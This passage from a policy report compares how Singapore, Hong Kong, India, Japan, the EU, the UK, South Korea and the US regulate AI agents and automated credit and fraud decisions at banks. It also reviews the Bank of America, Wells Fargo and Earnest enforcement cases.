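Suppose a Singapore bank has an agent that handles personal loans of up to S$10,000. The agent receives 4,000 applications a month and refuses 1,500 of them without an employee reviewing them. The bank also has a tool that condenses a company's 40-page accounts into one page for the analyst who decides on business loans. The bank might rate the agent and the tool on the three factors as follows.

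| Factor | Credit agent | Document summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | A wrong refusal costs a customer a loan | An omission may mislead an analyst |
| Complexity | Language model with several data sources; the steps vary from case to case | Language model with one document in and one page out |
| Reliance | No employee sees a refusal before it takes effect | An analyst has the full accounts and makes the decision |
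| Likely rating | High | Low, if analysts check the accounts |

If 2% of the credit agent's refusals are wrong, it turns away 30 good applicants a month. The high rating would justify independent validation, detailed records and close monitoring. The bank could also rely less on the agent by having an underwriter review each refusal. At ten minutes per refusal, this would take 250 hours a month, less than two full-time jobs. The bank may still decide against it, but because of the assessment it would do so deliberately.

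The summariser's rating is less secure. Suppose it handles 500 sets of accounts a month and leaves out something important, such as a lawsuit, in 2% of them, or ten. If the analysts always read the accounts, they will catch most of these omissions. If they get used to the summaries and open only one set of accounts in five, about eight of the ten will go unnoticed. The software hasn't changed, but it now has a substantial influence on lending, so its rating should rise. A bank that assesses reliance from the process diagram instead of from what analysts do will miss this.

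The way a bank combines the factors also matters. Suppose it scores each from 1 to 3 and treats an average above 2.5 as high. The credit agent scores 3 on everything, so it is rated high. A simple agent that freezes accounts by fixed rules might score 3 for impact, 1 for complexity and 3 for reliance, which averages 2.3. The strictest controls would not apply to it because it is simple, even though it can cut someone off from their salary. It would be safer to let impact set a minimum rating that a low complexity score can't reduce.

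### Two start dates, and more to come on agents

MAS expects institutions to meet the sections on oversight and risk management systems from October 7, 2027. It expects them to meet the sections on life cycle controls and capability by October 7, 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

This timetable is the clearest change from the draft, which proposed a single 12-month transition period (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, 2025). The scope and the four main areas remained after the consultation.

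The order makes sense, because a bank can't match its controls to materiality until it has found and rated its AI. But the controls that help customers most come last. If a bank launched a loan agent in December 2026, the agent could refuse applicants for 22 months before MAS expected the bank to meet the guidelines on testing and human oversight. The process will have taken almost three years from the consultation to the final start date, whereas the FCA revised its examples after six weeks.

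MAS also accepts that the guidelines may not be enough for agents, and plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful. In July 2026, MAS and its industry partners published a framework of safeguards for agents in finance (Berita Harian, *MAS rangka perlindungan ejen AI sektor kewangan*, 2026). Agents in areas such as wealth management could face more safety checks before they carry out a task (CNA, *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services*, 2026). In November, Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister and MAS chairman, announced safe transactions by agents as one of three national AI missions for finance, alongside preventing financial crime and financing small businesses (Gan, *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*, 2026).

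Ravi Menon, who used to run MAS, wants firm limits on what agents can do with clients' money. He asked why an agent should have looser boundaries than an experienced portfolio manager (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). In the same article, Alvin Tan, a minister of state, supports guardrails as long as they are proportionate to the risk.

Menon's comparison is a good starting point, but it understates the problem of volume. A human underwriter who can approve loans of up to S$10,000 might handle 20 a day. If the credit agent had the same limit and approved all 4,000 applications at the maximum, it would lend S$40 million in a month. An agent therefore needs limits on each decision and on its total activity, and probably on how fast it can act.

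### Which parts bind

The guidelines are not binding, and the MindForge handbook has even less force. A bank's binding duties come from other rules. For example, the MAS notice on technology risk limits unplanned downtime of each critical system to four hours in any 12 months. If an agent became essential to processing payments, the bank could break that rule if the agent failed and there was nothing to replace it. Singapore's limits on unsecured borrowing also apply whether an agent or an employee approves the loan.

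The guidelines may have more effect in practice than their status suggests. Hogan Lovells thinks MAS will be more likely to assess AI governance in its routine inspections and its reviews of particular topics.

### Hong Kong, India and Japan

Other Asian authorities have set out fewer or different expectations. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority issued general principles on AI in November 2019. They made a bank's board and senior management accountable for AI-driven decisions and covered explainability, validation and suppliers. Its August 2024 circular on generative AI is more specific about customers. It says a bank should keep a human in the loop in the early stages of using generative AI with customers. Where practicable, customers should be able to opt out and ask for a person to step in. If a bank can't offer an opt-out, it should give customers a way to have the decision reviewed.

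The Hong Kong circular specifies some of what a wronged customer can ask for, while Singapore's guidelines mostly cover the bank's internal controls and leave appeals to the FEAT principles. But a human in the loop during the "early stages" is a temporary safeguard, and a bank moving towards AI-native operation will want to know when those stages end.

In August 2025, a committee set up by the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) published 26 recommendations, known as FREE-AI, including that each bank have an AI policy approved by its board. The committee also proposed that banks remain liable for customers' losses, but that the RBI be lenient about a first or isolated AI failure if the bank had proper safeguards, and not about repeated breaches or gross negligence. This would give banks a strong incentive to build the controls and report their failures. It could also let banks use a list of controls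 as a partial defence, as supporters of outcome-based supervision fear, although keeping banks liable would protect customers from the worst effects.

Japan's Financial Services Agency was more worried about banks doing too little with AI. In a March 2025 discussion paper, it warned of the risk of not adopting the technology, and it preferred to rely mainly on existing rules while it looked for gaps in them.

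| Authority | Document | Most specific point for an AI agent | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAS, Singapore | Guidelines, October 2026 | Rate each use by impact, complexity and reliance | Guidance |
| HKMA, Hong Kong | Circular on generative AI, August 2024 | Human in the loop at first; opt-out or review for customers | Guidance |
| RBI, India | FREE-AI committee report, August 2025 | Leniency for a first failure if safeguards were in place | Recommendations |
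| Financial Services Agency, Japan | Discussion paper, March 2025 | Use existing rules and look for gaps | Discussion |

None of these four documents creates a legal duty by itself. The RBI issues binding directions, including on digital lending, and could make the committee's recommendations binding in the same way. South Korea has gone further and legislated duties for high-impact AI, including AI that screens loan applicants.

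### Cost and paperwork

Industry groups supported the aims of the MAS draft, and ASIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms in Asia, supported them strongly. The draft's cost was more contentious. Linklaters, in *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, considered the draft less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but still expected it to require major compliance work. Niño, in *Singapore Authorities Consider Stepping Up AI Risk Oversight In The Financial Industry*, called the proposal a step in the right direction but said some institutions might find it difficult and expensive.

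Small firms have the stronger complaint, because much of the cost doesn't shrink with the size of the business. If an institution needs one specialist to run its inventory and check its AI, at S$150,000 a year, the cost would be 3% of revenue for a payments company earning S$5 million and about 0.001% for a bank earning S$15 billion.

MAS's answer is proportionality and the longer timetable. It reported "strong support" among respondents for a principles-based approach that varies with risk, and said that institutions should assess how best to meet the expectations given the nature and scale of their AI use. Respondents had an interest in flexibility, so their support doesn't show that the cost is manageable. The draft did reduce the burden for some firms. A firm that had not made AI an integrated part of its business processes would need only basic policies. The Singapore branch of a foreign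 bank could use its parent's framework, according to *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (Sanganeria, 2026).

This relief would do little for a small AI-native bank, which uses AI in nearly every process and so would need most of the controls however few customers it had. This seems right, since wrongly refusing someone a loan does them the same harm whether the lender is small or large. But needing these controls may push small banks towards buying both the agent and its compliance documents from one supplier.

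The other objection is that a bank may produce the documents without controlling its agents any better. Its inventory might list the credit agent as highly material, with a named owner and human oversight. Six months later the owner has changed jobs, and the two people who monitor the agent have taken on four more agents. Every entry was true when written, and the bank could still present a complete file. Proportionality reduces the paperwork without making it more accurate.

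Supervisors can limit the problem by comparing the documents with something the bank didn't prepare for them. An agent needs an account on the bank's systems to change a customer's record, and the bank's technology staff can list every account with that permission. If that list has nine agents and the inventory has six, the board hasn't been overseeing three of them.

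## The view that customers need legal rights against automated decisions

Supervisors write guidance for banks, and it protects customers only if a supervisor notices a problem and acts. A supervisor that finds unlisted agents at a bank can tell the bank to bring them under control, but the people those agents turned down may never hear about it. Some lawmakers have therefore given customers rights, such as the right to have a person review an automated refusal. The European Union has gone furthest. Britain and South Korea have comparable rights, while US states have mostly left banks out of such laws.

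### Why a customer might need a right

A right to an explanation and a review lets customers, who know the facts of their own case, correct a bank's mistakes. For example, a bank's loan agent might refuse an applicant with two jobs because it read only one of the two payslips. Once somebody explains the refusal, the applicant can spot the error and send the missing payslip. A supervisor probably wouldn't find the error unless the agent made it thousands of times.

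Rights also depend less on a supervisor's staffing and priorities. A British customer can't sue over a breach of the Consumer Duty, and an American customer can't rely on the OCC's framework. Guidance is also easy to withdraw, and US agencies replaced their main guidance on model risk in 2026 without a vote in Congress. Legislators can weaken a right too, but they have to do it in public.

A bank has to prepare for such rights by having employees who can overturn a refusal and keeping records like those Singapore's MAS expects. A bank in Singapore that doesn't keep such records answers only to MAS, while a European bank may have to answer to the applicant in court.

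### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The best-known of these rights is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

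Article 22 bans such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law allows them, according to *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, a note by the law firm TLT. A company that relies on contract or consent must still let the person bring in a human, give their side and contest the decision. Lenders can often argue that automation is necessary for the contract, so in practice Article 22 mostly gives customers a right of appeal. But the ban applies whether or not a customer invokes it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out, so a bank breaks the law whenever it automatically refuses a customer without a valid exception.

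The leading case began when a lender refused a loan to a German woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving a poor score for her from the credit bureau SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA how it had worked out the score, but it explained its method only in general terms and treated the details as a trade secret. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and an administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled in December 2023.

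In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The court rejected the argument by SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that it only produced a number and the lender made the decision.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, identifies two grounds for the ruling. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", and a narrower reading would leave a gap. Under that reading, according to Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR*, the score wouldn't be a decision, so the bureau wouldn't have to explain it. The lender might owe an explanation but generally wouldn't have the information to give one, so the applicant would get nothing useful from either company.

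The court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as the decision. If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants below a certain score, the score almost certainly counts. The argument that it does is much weaker if the bank's underwriters approve 35 of those 100. Both the bank and an examiner can calculate the refusal rate from the bank's records.

The ruling matters for AI agents because a bank may want to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each refusal. If the employee is too rushed to disagree with the agent, a court could reasonably find that the agent made the decision. That finding would extend SCHUFA, which involved two separate companies, but European data protection authorities already disregard token human involvement, so the bank's position would be weak anyway. SCHUFA applies more directly to third-party AI. A supplier whose agent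 sends recommendations to a bank may itself be making automated decisions, with its own duties to the applicant.

The CJEU's ruling left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception for credit scoring, according to the National Law Review. It also left open how much an explanation has to contain, which a 2025 ruling involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria addressed.

### Credit scoring under the AI Act

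The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, works more like a product safety law. It puts duties on the companies that build and use AI systems, and these are heaviest for "high-risk" uses, which include evaluating people's creditworthiness and setting their credit scores. A bank can still use AI for these purposes, but it has to meet requirements on data, testing, records and human oversight.

The duties depend on the bank's role. A *provider* develops the system or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system. A bank that builds and uses its own loan agent is both, and a bank that buys one can become the provider if it substantially modifies the agent.

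| Stage | Provider's main duties | Deployer's main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, check the data, document the system, assess whether it complies and register it | Assess the effect on people's fundamental rights and assign competent staff to oversee it |
| In use | Monitor performance, correct faults and report serious incidents | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs, report serious incidents and tell applicants about the AI |

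If a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects an applicant, the Act also gives the applicant the right to ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act doesn't include a general right to human review, so customers have to look for one in other laws.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address several ways a bank might try to keep a loan agent off the high-risk list. An employee's approval of the output doesn't change the classification, because the system's purpose stays the same. Under the OCC's approach, by contrast, human approval can move an agent into a lower risk tier. The draft also treats an agent split into components as a single system, for example when one component reads payslips, another calculates a score and a third recommends a refusal.

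The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. A credit agent that analyses a person's transactions to predict whether they will repay would usually be profiling them.

Some of the draft's boundaries are harder to defend. Ordinary loans, mortgages and credit card limit increases count as essential services, but travel loans and premium credit cards don't. A person refused a travel loan may therefore have less protection than someone refused an ordinary loan of the same size by a similar model. In practice, a bank that uses one agent for both kinds of loan has to treat that agent as high-risk.

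An AI system that handles complaints about loan decisions is also outside the category, as long as it doesn't evaluate creditworthiness. That exemption may be narrow, because an agent can hardly decide whether a refusal was wrong without looking at the applicant's ability to repay. An agent that only sorts complaints and sends them to the right team is more likely to qualify.

The draft is not binding. The consultation closed on July 23, 2026, and the Commission was due to finish the guidelines by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026).

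### The exception for fraud detection

AI for detecting financial fraud is not high-risk under the credit category. DLA Piper (2026) explains that the Commission reads this exception narrowly, so detecting fraud must be the system's main purpose. Checks for money laundering don't qualify, but they mostly fall outside the credit category because they don't assess creditworthiness.

There are good reasons to treat fraud differently. A bank has only a second or two to block a payment on a stolen card, and it may need to update its model within hours when criminals change tactics. Detailed explanations could help criminals avoid the checks. Fast fraud detection also benefits honest customers.

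These reasons support stopping a suspicious payment, but are much weaker for freezing an account. The Act puts its strict controls on loan refusals rather than account freezes, even though a freeze can do more harm. A customer who is refused a €5,000 loan can apply to another lender the same afternoon, but one whose account is frozen on payday with €2,400 in it can't move the money and may miss the rent.

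Removing the exception wouldn't solve this. An agent that only freezes accounts doesn't assess creditworthiness, so it would stay outside the category. The draft guidelines list bank accounts and payments as essential services, but only for systems that check creditworthiness before giving access. This makes an AI system high-risk if it rejects an account application because of the applicant's credit history, but not if it only cuts off an existing customer's account. To change that, the EU would have to add a new entry to its list of high-risk uses.

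The exception can also affect loan applications. Under the draft, a tool that looks for forged payslips is exempt even if a lender uses its output to assess creditworthiness. If the tool flags a genuine payslip for its unusual layout, the applicant may lose the loan because of an AI system that didn't have to meet the high-risk requirements. The exception would be harder to claim if the tool were part of a larger loan agent, because the Commission would look at the agent as a whole.

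A better line would depend on what the system can do. An agent that can only flag a transaction or delay it briefly could keep the exemption, while one that can deny a customer access to an account for days could face high-risk duties. GDPR already works a little like this, since Article 22 can cover a fully automated freeze if it affects the customer seriously enough. But national laws may authorise automated fraud checks, so the protection is likely to vary between countries.

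### A later start, with a gap for existing systems

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to cover credit scoring from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to December 2, 2027. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. A company that follows an official standard can presume it meets the matching legal requirement, so missing standards made compliance harder and riskier.

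The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for the classification guidelines, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. More than 110 EU-based businesses lobbied for a two-year pause, the article reports, and they got 16 months.

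The rule for existing systems may matter more than the delay. If a bank puts a loan agent into service before December 2, 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The bank would have a reason to launch early and avoid improving the agent later. How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. Banks may replace the language model inside an agent every few months, and each replacement could alter which applicants the agent refuses. If regulators treat most replacements as significant, the exemption will end fairly quickly. Otherwise, some applicants could wait years for the Act's protection.

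### The second Consumer Credit Directive

For people applying for ordinary loans, the EU's second Consumer Credit Directive may be more useful than the AI Act. It covers most consumer credit up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" plans, but not mortgages. If a lender uses automated processing to assess an applicant's creditworthiness, the applicant can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their own view, and a review of the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an application after an automated assessment must tell the applicant about these options.

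The directive's wording closes a gap in GDPR. Article 22 applies only to decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so a bank can argue that it does not cover a refusal that an underwriter approved. The directive applies when the assessment *involves* automated processing, so an applicant can ask for a review even if an underwriter signed off on the agent's recommendation, however carefully the underwriter read the file.

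A directive needs national laws to put it into effect. Member states had until November 20, 2025 to pass them and were supposed to apply them from November 20, 2026, according to Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation*. The Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for not reporting that they had put the whole directive into law, according to Cyprus News Agency's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements*. The exceptions were Denmark, Hungary, Italy and Slovakia.

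That count probably overstates the problem, because a country can have most of the law in place and still receive a notice. France, for example, is on the Commission's list, but Vixio records it as having fully implemented the directive in September 2025. Some of the others will also have caught up since the notices went out. Denmark's parliament passed a law that takes effect on November 20, 2026, according to Monthio's *CCD2 implementation. What has happened and what it means for lenders*. But Ireland had still not published its legislation when A&L Goodbody reviewed the country's preparations in May 2026.

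A person generally can't enforce a directive against a private bank until national law puts it into effect. These delays could therefore leave two applicants refused by the same bank's agent in December 2026 with different rights, depending on which country's law governs their loans. The applicant in the slower country could still try Article 22, but would first have to show that the decision was fully automated or close to it.

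### Britain, South Korea and the US states

Britain kept GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22, with the main changes taking effect in February 2026. A bank no longer has to meet one of the old article's three exceptions for most automated decisions, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The bank must tell customers about significant automated decisions and let them respond, contest the result and get a person to intervene. These safeguards apply where there was no "meaningful" human involvement, so a rushed human approval shouldn't exempt the bank.

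The British and EU rules may have much the same effect on someone refused a loan, because an EU bank can often use the contract exception. They differ more when an agent freezes an account. An EU bank then needs an exception that covers the freeze, while a British bank can rely on a broader range of legal grounds and offer the safeguards afterwards.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, treats AI that screens loan applicants as "high-impact". Companies must manage its risks, arrange human oversight, keep records and be able to explain its results as far as is technically possible. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is trivial for a large bank, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it fines anyone. Customers probably get more from a 2024 change to the country's privacy law, which lets them request an explanation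 or review of a fully automated decision and, in some cases, refuse to accept it.

**The United States** has no general federal right to human review of an automated decision, although lenders must send adverse action notices. State privacy laws give people more rights, but often not against banks. Minnesota's law lets people question the result of profiling, learn the reason for it and have the decision reassessed if the data was wrong, but it exempts banks and credit unions. California's rules on automated decisions cover lending from 2027, but exempt personal data covered by federal financial privacy law, and most of the data a bank holds about its customers falls into that category. Colorado's original 2024 AI law covered lending and offered an appeal to a person where technically feasible, but legislators postponed it in 2025 after industry opposition.

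Whether states can keep regulating AI is in dispute. The US Senate voted 99–1 in 2025 against blocking state AI laws, but President Trump later backed another attempt (Insurance Journal, *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws*, 2025). In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate the AI industry and warned of a potential threat to the financial system. They wanted power to enforce federal rules and didn't want those rules to override state ones (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

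Their letter was about AI development in general, so it isn't a demand for rights against bank decisions. Still, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts it with the federal banking agencies' guidance that year, which had left out agentic AI. The OCC published its framework six weeks later. The states don't entirely agree on the role of federal law. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, Colorado's attorney general accepts that good federal standards should override state law in most areas if states can enforce them, but opposes broad limits on state laws before such standards exist.

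| Law | What a customer can ask for | Can it cover an account freeze? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Human intervention and a chance to contest | Yes, if fully automated and serious enough | In force |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Explanation, human intervention and review | No | Depends on national law |
| EU AI Act | Explanation of the AI's role | Not if the system only detects fraud | High-risk rules apply from December 2027 |
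| UK 2025 Act | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest | Yes, without meaningful human involvement | In force |
| South Korean privacy law | Explanation or review; refusal in some cases | Yes, if fully automated and serious enough | In force |

### Overlap and delay

Banks object that these laws require what they already do. An EU bank whose agent refuses a €5,000 loan may have to comply with GDPR, the Consumer Credit Directive and, eventually, the AI Act, on top of banking rules about risk and record-keeping. The laws use different terms, and different authorities may enforce them.

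The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates EU bank supervision, compared the AI Act with banking and payments law in November 2025. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector*. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* describes how the Act's duties to monitor high-risk systems, keep logs and report incidents complement similar duties in banking law. The EBA planned to promote a common approach among national supervisors in 2026 and 2027.

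The EBA's finding doesn't settle the objection, because two consistent laws can still make a bank do the same work twice. Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions* notes that both the EBA and the European Parliament want to avoid unnecessary burdens. The AI Act already lets banks meet several of its duties through their existing internal controls, and its right to an explanation applies only where other EU law doesn't provide one. Much of the remaining overlap is between duties to supervisors and duties to customers, but a log that a bank keeps for its examiner doesn't help a refused applicant who can't ask what it contains.

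Banks also worry about delay, because they automate lending partly for its speed. But a right to review needn't slow down the original decision. Suppose a bank's agent refuses 10,000 applications a month, and 3% of the applicants ask for a person to look again. At half an hour each, the 300 reviews would take 150 hours, or roughly one full-time job. If an underwriter instead spent ten minutes on every refusal before it took effect, the work would take almost 1,700 hours.

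The right to a review costs little because most people don't use it. If 2% of the refusals are wrong, the agent turns away 200 good applicants a month. Even if they are five times as likely as the average applicant to ask for a review, only 30 will ask, and the other 170 will go without the loan or borrow elsewhere. The successful reviews could help those 170 if the bank searched its records for the same mistake, but a supervisor is much better placed to insist on that than any one applicant.

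## What happens when automated fraud and credit decisions are wrong

Few wronged customers ask for a review, so it matters a great deal how many are wronged. A large bank makes so many decisions that even a tiny error rate can wrong thousands of people a day.

### Why most fraud alerts are false

Suppose a bank handles 10 million card payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its system catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate payments.

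- Fraud caught: 1,000 × 0.9 = 900
- False positives: 9,999,000 × 0.001 = 9,999
- Share of alerts that are right: 900 / (900 + 9,999) ≈ 8%

About eleven of every twelve alerts concern a legitimate payment. Legitimate payments outnumber fraudulent ones by almost 10,000 to one, so even a very small error rate on them produces far more alerts than fraud does. Over a year, the bank would stop about 3.65 million legitimate payments.

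In practice, these errors cluster on certain customers. A system that treats transfers abroad as suspicious, for example, will keep stopping transfers by the same migrant workers. If the errors fell at random, a customer who pays by card twice a day would have roughly an even chance of at least one wrong refusal a year, which would be only a nuisance.

The bank can change these numbers by moving its threshold, the score above which it flags a payment. The table shows three possible thresholds for the same bank, assuming the average fraudulent payment is $200.

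| Setting | Fraud caught | Good payments flagged | False positives a day | Alerts that are right | Fraud missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 75% | 0.03% | 3,000 | 20% | $50,000 |
| Middle threshold | 90% | 0.1% | 9,999 | 8% | $20,000 |
| Low threshold | 95% | 0.3% | 29,997 | 3% | $10,000 |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one prevents $30,000 of fraud a day and stops about 7,000 more good payments, which saves the bank about $4.30 for each extra good payment stopped. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one saves only 50 cents for each. That may be worthwhile if the customer just has to confirm the payment by text message. If the bank freezes the account, the harm far outweighs the saving, but the customer bears most of that harm unless the law makes the bank pay for it.

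The right threshold also depends on how much fraud there is. If fraud rose tenfold, about 47% of the alerts at the middle threshold would be correct, instead of 8%. A bank facing that much fraud has good reason to trust its alerts more, although it would still stop almost 10,000 legitimate payments a day. Bank of America was in roughly this position in 2020.

### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid out unemployment benefits for 12 states on prepaid debit cards. Criminals claimed benefits they weren't entitled to and stole money from real claimants' cards. Reports of unauthorised transactions surged over the summer of 2020. The bank had been investigating these reports by, for example, comparing the location of a withdrawal with the customer's habits, checking footage from its cash machines and calling the customer.

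On September 28, 2020, the bank started running the reports through an automated filter with three indicators. If a report met any of them, the bank automatically concluded that no error had occurred and, for most of the next six months, also froze the account, according to the *Consent Order* (2022) that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued against the bank.

The first indicator covered reports of cash withdrawals made with a PIN, so the bank refused everyone who said a thief had taken their money from a cash machine, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2025). The cards also had only a magnetic strip until July 2021, although the bank had been putting chips, which make a card harder to copy, in its other consumer debit cards since 2014.

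Candace Koole, one of the customers in the court case, discovered the problem when a shop declined her card for groceries. Somebody had withdrawn $8,760 from her account over nine days. She reported it at once, and the bank froze her account the same day and refused her claim the next day. The freeze lasted 77 days, and she got the money back after 96 days, just after she and other customers sued.

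The bank used the filter alone to decide reports from more than 100,000 cardholders, and the CFPB counted about 188,000 denied reports from people the bank had wronged. The bank also ran the filter on old cases and took back more than 11,000 refunds it had already investigated and paid in California. Some customers with frozen accounts faced eviction, foreclosure or the loss of their car.

Customers in California generally had to prove their identity to the state's unemployment agency before the bank would unfreeze their accounts. In August 2020, that agency answered and resolved 1% of its incoming calls. Until March 2021, the bank made exceptions only for hardship complaints that reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media.

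The bank had reason to expect the errors. In an internal presentation from September 2020, it acknowledged that finding fraud required a detailed review of specific accounts and called such a review "unmanageable" at that volume. The public learned of the problem from cardholders, many of whom had gone to ABC7 News, a local television station, for help. Others sued, and in June 2021 the court in *Yick v. Bank of America* (2021) barred the bank from considering the filter's results when it investigated the California claims. The regulators issued their orders more than a year later, in July 2022.

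Regulators found that the bank had broken consumer protection laws, not any rule about automation. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act requires a bank to investigate a reported error in good faith and normally to finish within ten business days, and the CFPB found that running a filter wasn't a reasonable investigation. It also found that the denials and freezes were unfair and that taking back the old refunds was abusive, both violations of the Consumer Financial Protection Act. The OCC (2022) found unfair or deceptive practices under the Federal Trade Commission Act.

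The CFPB fined Bank of America $100 million and the OCC fined it $125 million. The bank also had to refund the wrongly denied claims, pay a lump sum for the harm done while accounts were frozen, and let customers seek more from an independent administrator. The CFPB's case summary, *Bank of America, N.A* (2022), puts the total harm at hundreds of millions of dollars. The order bans the bank from refusing these claims or freezing these accounts solely because of an automated fraud filter.

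The bank consented to the CFPB's order without admitting or denying the findings. According to American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*, the bank says that it has fully compensated the customers who sued, and that their case would also reward criminals because nobody can reliably tell criminals from real cardholders. California's auditor did estimate $10.4 billion in fraudulent claims by January 2021. But the difficulty of telling the two groups apart is a reason to review individual cases, which the bank had stopped doing.

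The lawsuit is still pending. On August 18, 2026, the court let the main claims go to trial, including claims for triple and punitive damages, according to *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion* (2026) by Altshuler Berzon, the customers' lawyers.

The case somewhat supports the view that existing rules are enough, since regulators punished the bank without any law on AI. It more strongly supports the argument for customer rights, because customers who could sue got the filter stopped in California a year before the regulators acted.

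### Wells Fargo's account freezes

From at least 2011 to October 2016, an automated system at Wells Fargo flagged accounts that might have received a fraudulent deposit, such as a forged cheque. Employees reviewed the alerts, but customers still lost access to their money. When the bank believed a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts too. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against Wells Fargo puts the number of affected customers at more than one million. On average, they couldn't reach their money for at least two weeks.

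That figure isn't a count of false positives, because some of the deposits must have been fraudulent. The CFPB objected to the bank's response. If a customer with $3,000 in savings pays in a suspicious $400 cheque, the bank can hold the $400 and leave the rest alone. The order requires Wells Fargo to use a narrower measure like this when it is reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. The bank had changed its practice before the order.

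The CFPB found that the freezes were unfair under the Consumer Financial Protection Act, the same law it used against Bank of America. Wells Fargo agreed to provide more than $160 million in redress for the freezes, with at least $150 for each affected customer. The order also imposed a $1.7 billion penalty, but that covers car loans, mortgages and overdraft fees as well, so it is a poor measure of how seriously the CFPB took the freezes. Customers' complaints helped the CFPB detect some of the violations, but the order came six years after the practice ended. The order terminated in January 2025.

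Both banks used older automated filters, not AI agents. An agent might have done better at Bank of America, because it could have checked each withdrawal against the customer's location and habits, which the bank thought impossible at that volume. But the agent's mistakes might have been harder to find. A judge could describe the filter's main rule in a sentence and forbid it, which might not be possible with an agent that weighs each case differently.

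### No public case involving a bank's own agent

As of early December 2026, no publicly documented case shows a bank's own AI agent harming customers by wrongly refusing credit or freezing accounts. One likely reason is that few banks let agents make these decisions alone. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise treating banks' claims about AI adoption with some scepticism.

Some cases may also have gone unnoticed. Galletti (2026) warns in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an agent's unexpected actions may be hard to spot as they happen, and that the problems can compound if the agent keeps working in the bank's systems. A customer who receives an ordinary refusal letter may not know that an agent was involved.

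Banks have had trouble in 2026, apparently with outside AI agents rather than their own. *Breaking news* (Marcus, 2026) relays an October Axios report that bank executives were alarmed and racing to restrict access to their systems. An outside agent that gets into a customer's account is a security problem, and supervisors can learn little from it about how well a bank's own agent judges loan applications.

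### Two credit cases with opposite results

Lending errors are harder to notice than wrongly frozen accounts. A refused applicant rarely knows how other applicants were treated, so people usually find unfair patterns only by comparing thousands of decisions.

Earnest, a US student loan company, used algorithmic models to decide who could borrow and on what terms. One input was the "cohort default rate", the average rate at which borrowers from a particular college default. Two graduates with identical incomes and credit records could therefore get different results if they had attended different colleges. The Massachusetts attorney general alleged that this variable made the models more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

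The attorney general also objected to a "knockout rule" that automatically refused applicants because of their immigration status. ABA Banking Journal's *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) explains that Earnest applied such rules early in a three-stage process, so it might reject applicants without considering their finances. Earnest also allegedly failed to test its models for unequal effects and sent inaccurate adverse action notices, which made it harder for applicants to understand their creditworthiness.

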